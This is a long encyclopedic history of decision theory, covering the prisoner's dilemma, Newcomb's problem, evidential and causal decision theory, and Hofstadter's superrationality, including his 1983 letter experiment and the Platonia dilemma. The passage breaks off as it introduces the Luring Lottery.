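# Superrationality, timeless decision theory and logical decision theory: a history

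## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the value of a correlation

Superrationality, timeless decision theory and logical decision theory are successive attempts to answer whether a rational agent should defect against an exact copy of itself. Defecting means taking a gain at another's expense when both parties would do better if neither did so. Ordinary game-theoretic reasoning leads to defection even against a copy. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation, using reasoning he called superrationality. In 2009 and 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, developed a related idea into a formal theory, timeless decision theory. Updateless, functional and logical decision theories followed. All of these theories concern an agent who knows that someone else's choice will very probably match its own, but that it has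 no influence on that choice. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether this knowledge should affect the agent's decision, mostly through two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the twin

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with the form of the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first in each pair.

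| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row whatever Column does, and the principle of dominance is to choose an option that is better in every state of the world. Column can reason identically, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only her own move.

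This argument applies whoever the other player is. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy, or a near-copy, of the first. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past*, describes a version in which the player is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, move the copy far away and give both programs identical inputs, down to the whiteboard in the simulated room. Each program can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Since both run the same steps on the same inputs, they must make the same choice, so they end up with either a million each or a thousand each. Whatever the player writes on its own whiteboard will also appear on the copy's. Carlsmith concludes that the player controls, for all practical purposes, what the copy does, although no signal passes between them. A defender of dominance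 can accept that the moves will match and still defect, on the grounds that the million is either coming or not and taking the thousand does nothing to stop it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the second puzzle, Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time.

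Two-boxing dominates, because it yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yet nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent one, with most of the rest undecided or unfamiliar with the problem; in 2020 the figures were 39 and 31 percent.

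### Two formulas for expected utility

The two camps disagree about the probability term in the formula for expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and those probabilities must take some account of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Dominance reasoning does not apply here, because studying changes her chance of passing.

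Evidential decision theory (EDT) handles this with ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the possible states S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) has a different weight in the same place:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

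The expression A > S abbreviates the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Stalnaker proposed substituting P(A > S) for P(S | A) in May 1972, just after he came across Newcomb's problem, in his *Letter to David Lewis* (published in 1980). He observed that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. If the act has no influence on S, P(A > S) equals P(S). Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and distinguished EDT from CDT. Other versions of CDT build the causal information into the states instead, and give the same answers in the cases discussed here. EDT and CDT agree in the student's case because studying is evidence of passing only because it helps to cause it.

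They part company in the prisoner's dilemma once the players are alike. Let p be the probability that the other player's move matches one's own, whichever move that is. The EDT agent computes:

- Cooperate: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p
- Defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

She cooperates when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which happens when p is above 5/7, or about 0.714. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Against someone who matches her choice 60 percent of the time, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so she defects.

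The CDT agent starts from q, the probability that the other player cooperates. Her own move has no effect on q, so she uses the same value for both options. Her expected payoff is 3q if she cooperates and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. The matching probability p is not used in the calculation. If she is certain that her copy will do as she does, she may well infer that it is going to defect and set q at zero, but defecting is still better by 1.

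Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor's accuracy is a, the EDT agent values one-boxing at 1,000,000a and two-boxing at 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a), so it prefers one-boxing when a exceeds 0.5005. At 99 percent accuracy, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The CDT agent assigns a fixed probability q that the opaque box contains the million, so it values one-boxing at 1,000,000q and two-boxing at $1,000 more, whatever the predictor's accuracy.

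The thresholds differ so much because the payoffs differ. An EDT agent cooperates, or takes one box, when the odds of a match exceed the gap between the two mismatched outcomes divided by the gap between the two matched ones. That ratio is 5 to 2 in the dilemma above and 1,001,000 to 999,000, barely more than even, in Newcomb's problem. The two theories therefore recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

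### Lewis's identification of the two puzzles

The algebra is similar because the two puzzles share a structure. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that they are the same puzzle, and that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem of her own. In Lewis's version, a prisoner who defects takes a visible $1,000, and one who cooperates declines it, which gives the other prisoner $1 million. Each prisoner may therefore also get $1 million, but she cannot influence whether she does. She gets it if and only if the other prisoner declines his $1,000, whereas in Newcomb's problem she gets it if and only if someone predicts that she will decline hers.

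Lewis removed the last difference between the two problems by relaxing the requirements on the prediction. It need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose outcome could be used to predict the choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. The other prisoner, as a human being in the same position, also serves as a replica, though a less reliable one.

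Even a poor replica of the agent can make EDT and CDT conflict. Lewis averaged the agent's confidence that the predictive process is right if she takes the thousand and her confidence that it is right if she declines. The two theories conflict when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by that of the million, which gives the same 0.5005 as before. Some philosophers had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach anything, and Lewis could answer that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But whether a prisoner's dilemma produces the conflict depends on its payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' choices must match more than five times in seven for EDT and CDT to disagree, and below that the EDT agent defects too. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have also argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

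Lewis held that it is rational to defect however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, since each would get her million or not regardless of what she did. He later called choosing otherwise an irrational policy of "managing the news". The obvious objection is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can also concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays according to the act she forecasts, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

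### The chewing-gum case

Judged only by the wealth of one-boxers, EDT looks like the better theory, but its critics have a case in which following the correlation is plainly a mistake. In the traditional version, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) replaces smoking with chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer and people tend to let what they know about the world override the premises of a puzzle.

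A study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 percent of those who do not. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum protects against abscesses because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria responsible. Carriers of the gene tend both to chew gum and to die of abscesses, which produces the correlation between the two. The first study's figures must be approximate, since no mixture of 89 and 8 percent comes to 90.

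Suppose 95 percent of chewers carry the gene and 5 percent of non-chewers do. An EDT agent who does not know whether she has the gene puts her risk of death at about 85 percent if she chews and 15 percent if she abstains, so she abstains. A CDT agent holds the probability of the gene fixed. Chewing then lowers her risk by 10 percentage points if she has the gene and by 3 if she doesn't, so she chews. Her choice is hard to fault, because abstaining is evidence that an agent lacks the gene but makes her more likely to die whether or not she has it.

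Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defense". The agent can notice her inclination to chew before she decides. Once she has counted that inclination as evidence about the gene, chewing gives her no further evidence, so an EDT agent may chew. But the defense's proponents think the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so accepting it means giving up the one-box answer that made EDT attractive.

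### Causing, indicating and reasoning alike

In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers who follow dominance in cases like the gum case to explain how Newcomb's problem is different. Yudkowsky quotes the challenge at length, and many two-boxers think there is no difference. An answer has to distinguish three ways in which one's own choice can correlate with another agent's choice or any other fact. Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to illustrate the distinction.

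One way two choices can be correlated is that one affects the other. A scribe who copies down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. In the same way, the first player's move can affect the choice of a second player who sees it before moving. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both take account of this effect.

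One fact can also be evidence of another without any such dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The gene and the gum are more closely connected, since the gene helps to cause the chewing, but a different choice about chewing still wouldn't change whether the person has the gene.

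Two calculators working out the same sum are also correlated. Anyone who sees 7336 on one of them after entering 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will show the same result for that entry, though neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function. A shared manufacturer isn't needed, since calculators that humans and aliens had built independently, on opposite sides of the universe, would agree as well. The twin in the prisoner's dilemma is related to the player in this way, and so is Newcomb's predictor to the agent, if she forecasts by running an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. The gene is not, because it computes nothing about what the agent will decide.

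Yudkowsky offers a test that even a causal theorist can apply, which is to ask what a CDT agent would bind herself to do if she had the chance in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she will commit to taking one box, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill it. She has no reason to commit to giving up gum. Newcomb's problem and the gum problem therefore differ by CDT's own standards, at least before the prediction. The test does not show that she should still take one box after the predictor has gone, so a two-boxer can accept it.

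An agent who counted causation and shared reasoning, but not mere evidence, would choose differently from both standard theories:

| Case | Where the correlation comes from | EDT | CDT | Causation and shared reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Both players reason identically | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | The predictor models the agent's reasoning | One box | Two boxes | One box |
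| Chewing gum | A gene | Abstain | Chew | Chew |

The idea that choices can depend on each other through shared reasoning runs from the symmetry arguments of the 1960s to logical decision theory. Neither of the standard formulas has a term for this dependence, because conditional probability treats the correlation with the twin's choice the same as the correlation with the gene, and causal probability leaves out both.

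## The symmetry argument before 1983

In *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport published an argument for cooperation between players who reason alike. J. V. Howard credits the argument to Rapoport in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), but adds that he did not press it strongly. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it up in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and did press it strongly. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis defended a version for the one-shot game in 1977 and again in 1985, and held that reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions.

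Rapoport's larger complaint was about the word "rational". In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so two self-interested players cannot both end up worse off than they might have been, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma. Marinoff's doctoral thesis at University College London, *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes Rapoport's 1966 conclusion that either rationality has no clear definition in games like the prisoner's dilemma, or the definition that works for zero-sum games leads to paradox when theorists extend it to them. Rapoport later suggested splitting the concept into individual and collective rationality.

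That distinction gives a player who cares only about her own payoff no reason to cooperate, but the symmetry argument is meant to give her one. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument runs as follows.

1. Both players are completely rational and know everything relevant about the game. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
2. They are in the same position, since the payoffs look the same from either side and neither has information that the other lacks.
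3. Completely rational players in the same position make the same choice, just as two good students who add up the same figures get the same total.
4. So either both get 3 or both get 1. The outcomes in which one gets 5 and the other 0 cannot occur.
5. Each prefers 3 to 1.
6. So each should cooperate.

In the symmetry argument, each player needs only to believe that the other reasons the same way. Neither has to care about the other or trust him. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on Rapoport's memorial website, instead bases cooperation on trust. In that essay, a promise to cooperate does not solve the problem, because each prisoner must then decide whether to keep it, and that decision is another prisoner's dilemma. The prisoners escape only if each is trustworthy and believes that the other is too.

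The third premise is more doubtful than the comparison with students suggests. A sum has one right answer, but either choice in a game might be rational, in which case two rational players could choose differently. The argument also risks circularity. J. V. Howard observes that the assumption that players know each other to be rational has no clear content until "rational" is defined, and nobody had defined it satisfactorily for games that are not zero-sum. If the right definition includes the principle of dominance, both players defect and each gets 1, but they have still chosen alike and the first five lines of the argument are still true.

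### The disputed step

A defender of dominance can therefore accept everything in the argument except its conclusion. Row needs the claim "if I cooperated, Column would cooperate too", which does not follow from "we will choose alike".

The example of the students shows why. Suppose both correctly arrive at 7336. If the first had slipped and written 7335, the second would still have written 7336. But if the figures on the page had added up to something else, both students would have written something else. Both statements are compatible with the fact that their answers match. The same two kinds of supposition are possible for Row and Column. Causal decision theorists vary Row's choice while holding Column's fixed, and then cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if he cooperates and by 1 if he defects. The symmetry argument depends on holding the likeness fixed instead, so that both choices change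 together and cooperating raises her payoff by 2.

If defection is the rational choice, a Row who cooperated would not be completely rational. The argument's first premise, that both players are completely rational, would then be false, and Row would lose her reason for expecting Column to match her choice. Row can answer that she doesn't yet know which choice is rational. She can treat "cooperation is rational" and "defection is rational" as open hypotheses, and see that both players get 3 under the first and 1 under the second. But preferring the first outcome doesn't make the first hypothesis true. Row would need a theory of rationality on which the better payoff makes cooperation rational, and the symmetry argument alone does not supply one. The game theorist Ken Binmore later published an extended rebuttal of the argument.

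Many readers also feel that the argument undermines itself. Once Row has concluded that both will cooperate, she expects 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, which gives her a reason to defect. The usual answer is that Column will have the same second thought, and they will end up with 1 each. That answer relies on the disputed step again, because it works only if their reasoning matches at every stage, including the last, and if Row may treat a change in her own mind as a change in his.

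J. V. Howard compares the argument with other cases in which people act so as to "necessitate" something they cannot cause. In one, from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, a Calvinist abstains from sin in order to have been saved. In another, a citizen knows that a single vote will almost certainly not decide the election, but votes because similarly disposed citizens will then have voted too. If God chose whom to save without consulting a forecast of their conduct, abstinence is only a sign of salvation, as chewing gum is a sign of the gene. The voting case is closer to the twin's, since the voters' choices resemble each other because of how the voters think, though real voters are very poor copies of one another.

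### How likely is a match?

Outside the idealized case, Row cannot be certain that Column reasons as she does. Marinoff tries to build this uncertainty into Rapoport's idea of collective rationality. On this definition, a collectively rational prisoner maximizes evidential expected utility and sets the probability that the two choices match equal to the probability that the other prisoner is also collectively rational. With the payoffs used here, she cooperates if that probability exceeds 5/7.

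The definition refers to the thing it defines, as Marinoff admits, but the practical problem is worse. In a single game without communication, neither prisoner has a record of the other's past choices or any way to learn his present intentions. Two collectively rational prisoners who underrate each other will both defect.

The threshold of 5/7 also depends on the odd assumption that a partner who is not collectively rational is certain to do the opposite of whatever Row does. Suppose instead that such a partner always defects, and let r be the probability that Column reasons as Row does and so matches her. Cooperating is then worth 3r to Row. Defecting is worth 1, because if she defects, Column does too, whether or not they reason alike. She should therefore cooperate whenever r is above one third. An evidential reasoner needs a view about how the players who don't think like her will act,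 as well as the ones who do.

### Nigel Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard, another game theorist, found a way to reach cooperation that doesn't require the players to be alike. He replaced the original game with a "metagame", the game that would exist if one player chose a strategy knowing the other's. In the first-level metagame, Column chooses one of four policies for responding to Row's move: always cooperate, match her move, do the opposite, or always defect. Both players still defect, because always defecting earns Column more than matching if Row cooperates and the same if she defects.

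At the second level, Row responds to Column's policy. She can choose either move in reply to each of his four policies, so she has 2⁴, or 16, possible plans. Her best plan is to make the best reply to each policy.

| Column's policy | Row's best reply | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 5, 0 |
| Match Row's move | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 5, 0 |
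| Always defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

Against this plan, Column gets 3 by matching and at most 1 by any other policy. So he matches, Row cooperates, and neither can gain by switching. Rapoport wrote about the result in "Escape from Paradox" (*Scientific American*, 1967), and according to Marinoff he thought it reconciled individual with collective rationality. Howard published his book *Paradoxes of Rationality* in 1971.

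The metagame escape requires Column to see or predict Row's move so that he can match it, and Row to know Column's policy so that she can respond to it. The prisoners have neither kind of knowledge, so they are still playing the original game. If they had both, cooperation would not be puzzling, because Row's defection would cause Column's, and a causal decision theorist would cooperate too. Marinoff points out that a prisoner who thinks her partner has been persuaded to cooperate by the metagame argument still has as much reason to exploit him.

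### The other prisoner as a predictor

Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Nozick had put Newcomb's problem to many people. Almost all found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were being silly. Nozick himself favored dominance.

In 1975 the political scientist Steven Brams carried a proposed solution of Newcomb's problem over to the prisoner's dilemma. Brams credited the central idea to John Ferejohn. It is to describe the possible states of the world by whether the prediction is right, and no longer by what the predictor forecast. Suppose that Column predicts Row's move and then makes the same move himself. Row's payoffs become:

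| | Column predicts correctly | Column predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 5 |

Neither option is now better in both columns, so dominance does not settle the choice, and Row has to compare expected utilities. She cooperates if she thinks the probability that Column is right is again above 5/7. Rapoport noted in a published comment that such probabilities are hard to arrive at.

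A more serious objection is that Row's own choice helps determine which column she is in. If Column has predicted cooperation, and so cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating, which makes his prediction correct, or 5 by defecting, which makes it incorrect. Comparing 3 with 5 repeats the dominance argument, but Brams's table puts the two payoffs in different columns, so comparing payoffs within each column leaves this comparison out. The relabeling is legitimate if the likeness should stay fixed while Row considers her options, but that was the point in dispute.

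Davis had considered partners who are alike because both are rational. In 1979, when Lewis treated the other prisoner as an imperfect predictor, he pointed out that partners may equally be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. If two prisoners both tend to panic under questioning, each one's choice may be good evidence of the other's, and an evidential reasoner can use that evidence without assuming that either is rational. The elaborate common knowledge in the symmetry argument's first premise can then be replaced by an estimate of how often the two choices match.

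Two players with similar characters may still make the same move no more often than chance would predict. Lewis noted that two prisoners may be alike in tending to choose at random. If two players each toss a fair coin, they have identical dispositions, but their moves match only half the time. Evidential and causal decision theory agree that both should defect in such a case.

Lewis, who argued for defecting even against a near-copy, disagreed with Davis about what a prisoner's partner would have done if she had chosen differently. He granted that because the prisoners are alike, those who decline the thousand are justified in expecting that their partners will probably decline it too. But on his view, a prisoner who declined and received her million would have had $1,001,000 had she taken the thousand, because her partner would still have declined.

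If the two puzzles are the same, as he argued, it is hard to defend cooperating in one and taking both boxes in the other, or the reverse. He wrote that cooperating with a like-minded partner and taking only the opaque box are "one opinion in two guises", and so are defecting and taking both. Someone who takes one box but defects against a near-copy has to justify the difference by the payoffs or by how reliably the prediction or the partner's choice matches their own.

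### Kant's universal law

The symmetry argument resembles an older idea in ethics. In 1785 Immanuel Kant proposed that one should act only on a principle that one could at the same time will to be a universal law. A prisoner who plans to defect while her partner cooperates fails this test, because her plan works only if he does not follow it too. The symmetry argument also rules out this outcome, in which she gets 5 and he gets 0. In both cases she must assess a way of choosing as though others used it too. Economists have since based an equilibrium concept, Kantian equilibrium, on this idea.

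Kant's test, however, concerns what a person could will everyone to do, whether or not anyone else will do it, while the symmetry argument depends on what Column will in fact do. If Row learns that Column is unlike her and will defect, the argument no longer applies, and she should defect too, to get 1 instead of 0. A Kantian might still allow her to protect herself, but only on a principle that everyone could adopt. The motives also differ. Row cooperates to get 3, and Kant denied moral worth to an act done only for advantage, even when duty requires it.

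The symmetry argument and Kantian ethics can also lead to different conduct when someone outside the game is harmed. The essay on Rapoport's website describes two firms, Castor and Pollux, that sell the same product. Each makes $1 million if both charge a high price and loses $1 million if both charge a low one, but either can capture the market by undercutting the other. If their managers reason alike, then by the symmetry argument both should keep the price high. This argument leaves out the customers' losses, whereas a Kantian manager would have to ask whether the policy could be a law for buyers as well as for sellers.

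## Hofstadter's superrationality, 1983–1985

Rapoport and Davis's symmetry argument reached a much larger audience in 1983, through a column in *Scientific American*. In the May issue, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) reported on two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.

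In a repeated game, a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation later, so even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate. That reason disappears in a single game. Hofstadter wrote in a postscript that he could not accept that a rational player always defects in a single game. He imagined having his radiator repaired in a Wyoming town he would never visit again. The garage could skip the work and he could pay with a bad check, but he would not write one, and he wanted to know why.

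### The letter to twenty friends

In June Hofstadter published the results of an experiment in a column that *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) later reprinted, along with a sequel from September and new postscripts. He had written to twenty friends and asked each to telephone him with one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, and a short reason. That move would count in nineteen games, one against each of the other friends, with the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, paid by *Scientific American*. The friends were not to consult anyone or expect to share the money later. Each was to try to make as much money as possible, not to beat the others.

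| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | – |
| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 |
| 0 | – | $19 |

If m of the other nineteen players cooperate, a player gets 3m dollars by cooperating and 5m + (19 − m) = 4m + 19 dollars by defecting. With the others' moves held fixed, defecting therefore pays at least $19 more.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each. The cooperators got $15 each, less than the $19 they would have had if everyone had defected.

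Several of the defectors relied on dominance. Sidney Nagel lay awake wanting to cooperate but could not justify it, since nothing he did would affect the others and he might as well treat their moves as fixed. Axelrod saw no reason to cooperate in a single game and defected without misgivings. Martin Gardner, the magazine's former mathematics columnist, thought defecting would maximize his money and cooperating would maximize his satisfaction. When he tried to work out what the others would do, he got caught in an endless regress that reminded him of Newcomb's problem, and he defected with regret.

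None of the cooperators Hofstadter quoted gave the reason he had hoped for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else. Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal, and Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning that Hofstadter wanted, but he defected. Buresh noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He calculated that a defector would then get about three times as much as a cooperator. He had used his own mind as a model of the others' to estimate their moves, but he chose as if his decision had no bearing on that estimate. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had left out a step, because if he was typical, the others would make the same calculation and also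 defect. Buresh's estimate was right, however, which suggests that the twenty friends did not all reason alike.

The experiment was a poor test of the symmetry argument. The letter described the friends as very bright, but it did not tell them that everyone would decide by reasoning alone and would know this about the others. Hofstadter added a paragraph saying this for the column's readers, and later wished he had included it in the letter. Dennett and Brenner clearly decided on other grounds.

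### Reasoning as arithmetic

Hofstadter introduced his argument with an analogy to election forecasts. If five of the first seven replies are for defection, one can guess that about 14 of all twenty will be, much as television networks project a national result from a few towns. Such projections work because similar voters under similar pressures vote in similar proportions, not because the early towns influence the later ones. He then reduced the sample to one person, and finally to the player herself, and asked how much she could infer about the others' choices from her own.

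Her own choice is some evidence of what the others will do, but not enough to justify cooperating. Suppose she initially treats every proportion of cooperators from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If she counts her own choice as the first observation, she should expect two thirds of the others to choose as she does. She then expects $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a match is above 5/7, so even an evidential reasoner should defect if she is typical only in the way that a voter is typical.

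The argument needs a stronger kind of likeness between players, which Hofstadter illustrated with arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the game described in the letter, and all the players use reasoning alone, they must also reach the same answer. Either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so they all cooperate.

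Hofstadter concluded that a player should cooperate even if the others' answers are already in front of her in sealed envelopes. To explain why, he imagined a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. Someone about to seal her own answer, 49, notices a mistake and changes it to 39. This changes her belief about what the others wrote, but not their answers. Similarly, a player who switches from D to C on reflection should conclude that the others had written C all along.

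The envelope example shows that a person can learn about settled facts by thinking, without influencing the past, but not that she should treat what she would learn as a reason for her choice. The person with the sum writes 39 because it is correct, regardless of what she wants the other envelopes to contain. A defector can accept the example and still expect the envelopes to contain D's.

Another of Hofstadter's stories concerns the hope of being the only defector. A music lover has a friend, Jane, whose taste is almost identical to hers. Two concerts are on the same night, and she plans to go to Concert A but would love to hear Jane's opinion of Concert B. Jane will also go to Concert A, for the same reasons. The more alike they are, the more useful Jane's report would be, but the less likely Jane is to go to Concert B. Similarly, the more closely a player's reasoning resembles the others',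 the less she can hope to defect while they cooperate.

This removes one motive for defecting, but the story leaves half of the dominance argument unanswered. A player who has given up hope of the $5 still gets $1 by defecting against a defector, and nothing by cooperating.

As in the earlier symmetry argument, the players need common knowledge that they are all rational. Hofstadter called such players superrational and defined them recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He also used the term "renormalized rationality", borrowing from physics, where the description of an electron includes its interactions with particles that themselves involve electrons. On his account, the players avoid Gardner's regress because, once they see that their situation is symmetric, they need only ask which move is better if everyone makes it.

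As Hofstadter defined superrationality, the advice to cooperate applies only among superrational players, and his friends turned out not to be such a group.

### The trouble with "choice"

Hofstadter thought the statement "if I choose C, everyone will choose C" was correct, but that the word "choose" made it misleading. To many people, the statement suggests a belief in telepathy. Children work out the answer to a division problem rather than choosing it. A superrational player likewise works out what reason requires, and can say only that if reasoning leads her to C, it will lead the others there too. Hofstadter also withdrew his invitation to readers to pick between a world of C's and a world of D's, because the players are not merely picking.

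This answers the charge of magic but creates a different problem. The last step of the argument is that players should cooperate because $57 is more than $19. If the rational answer is as fixed as the quotient 39, a player's preference for $57 should no more affect it than a child's fondness for 49 affects the quotient. But if the answer depends on her preference, she does seem to be choosing, and she needs to know what else would be different if she chose differently.

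One possible reply is that the comparison is itself part of the calculation. The players' reasoning produces C because it compares the two uniform outcomes and selects the better one, so its result is fixed but still depends on what the players want. To make the comparison, however, a player has to consider what would happen if the reasoning produced D, when in fact it produces C. This is like asking what would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 49, which is hard to answer. Timeless decision theory and its successors keep the analogy with arithmetic and try to give such suppositions a definite meaning.

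According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Hofstadter published no full theory of superrationality and conveyed the idea through examples. The wiki's reading of these examples is that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if she controlled the other player's policy. This principle does not explain why she should reason that way when she does not control the other player's policy.

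### Shared probabilities and the Platonia dilemma

Morgan's coin toss raised the question of whether superrational players might do better by randomizing. Suppose that two players each cooperate with the same probability p, using separate dice. Both cooperate with probability p², and each then gets 3. A player defects alone with probability p(1 − p) and gets 5, or cooperates alone with the same probability and gets nothing. Both defect with probability (1 − p)², and each gets 1. Her expected payoff is therefore:

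3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

If both players cooperate with probability p, each player's expected payoff rises from 1 at p = 0 to 2.25 at p = 1/2 and 3 at p = 1, so Hofstadter concluded that both should cooperate with probability 1.

A CDT agent instead gives the other player a separate probability of cooperating, q. Her own choice cannot change q, so she defects. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to set q equal to p before choosing the best p.

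Whether cooperating with certainty is the best shared plan depends on the payoffs. In the May column, Hofstadter had required the average of the two mismatched payoffs, 5 and 0, to be less than 3, so that players in a repeated game could not gain by taking turns exploiting each other. The same condition makes p = 1 the best plan here, since every other plan mixes in outcomes worth less than 3 on average. If a lone defector got 10, the expected payoff would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time, and each would expect about 3.67.

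Randomizing is essential in the Platonia dilemma, which Hofstadter invented for the June column. An eccentric trillionaire offers twenty leading rational thinkers a chance at a billion dollars. If exactly one of them sends a telegram, the sender gets the money; otherwise nobody gets anything. They are not allowed to communicate or agree to share the prize. If they all reason alike and do not use dice, either all of them send telegrams or none does, so nobody wins.

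Suppose instead that each player sends a telegram with probability p. A player wins if she sends one and the other nineteen do not, which has probability p(1 − p)¹⁹. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, solve the problem for n players by setting the derivative of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to zero. This gives 1 − p = (n − 1)p, so p = 1/n. Each of the twenty should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one player sends a telegram is about 38 percent, and each player's chance of winning the billion is a little under 2 percent.

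A player rolls the wrong face nineteen times in twenty. She is then sure to get nothing if she abides by the roll, so she may wonder why she shouldn't send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. He proposed that weak-willed players use a button that rolls the die and acts on the result automatically.

He explains in his reply what it means to have decided, but he gives her no reason to keep to the plan after a bad roll. Repeating the superrational argument at that point does not help, because each person who rolled badly would do better by sending a telegram with some small probability than by giving up. The plan that was best before the roll is therefore no longer best after it, a problem that updateless decision theory later addressed.

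### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended the June column with a real game that anyone could enter. The prize in his Luring Lottery was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. A reader could submit any number of entries by writing the number on a single postcard, and her chance of winning was proportional to that number.

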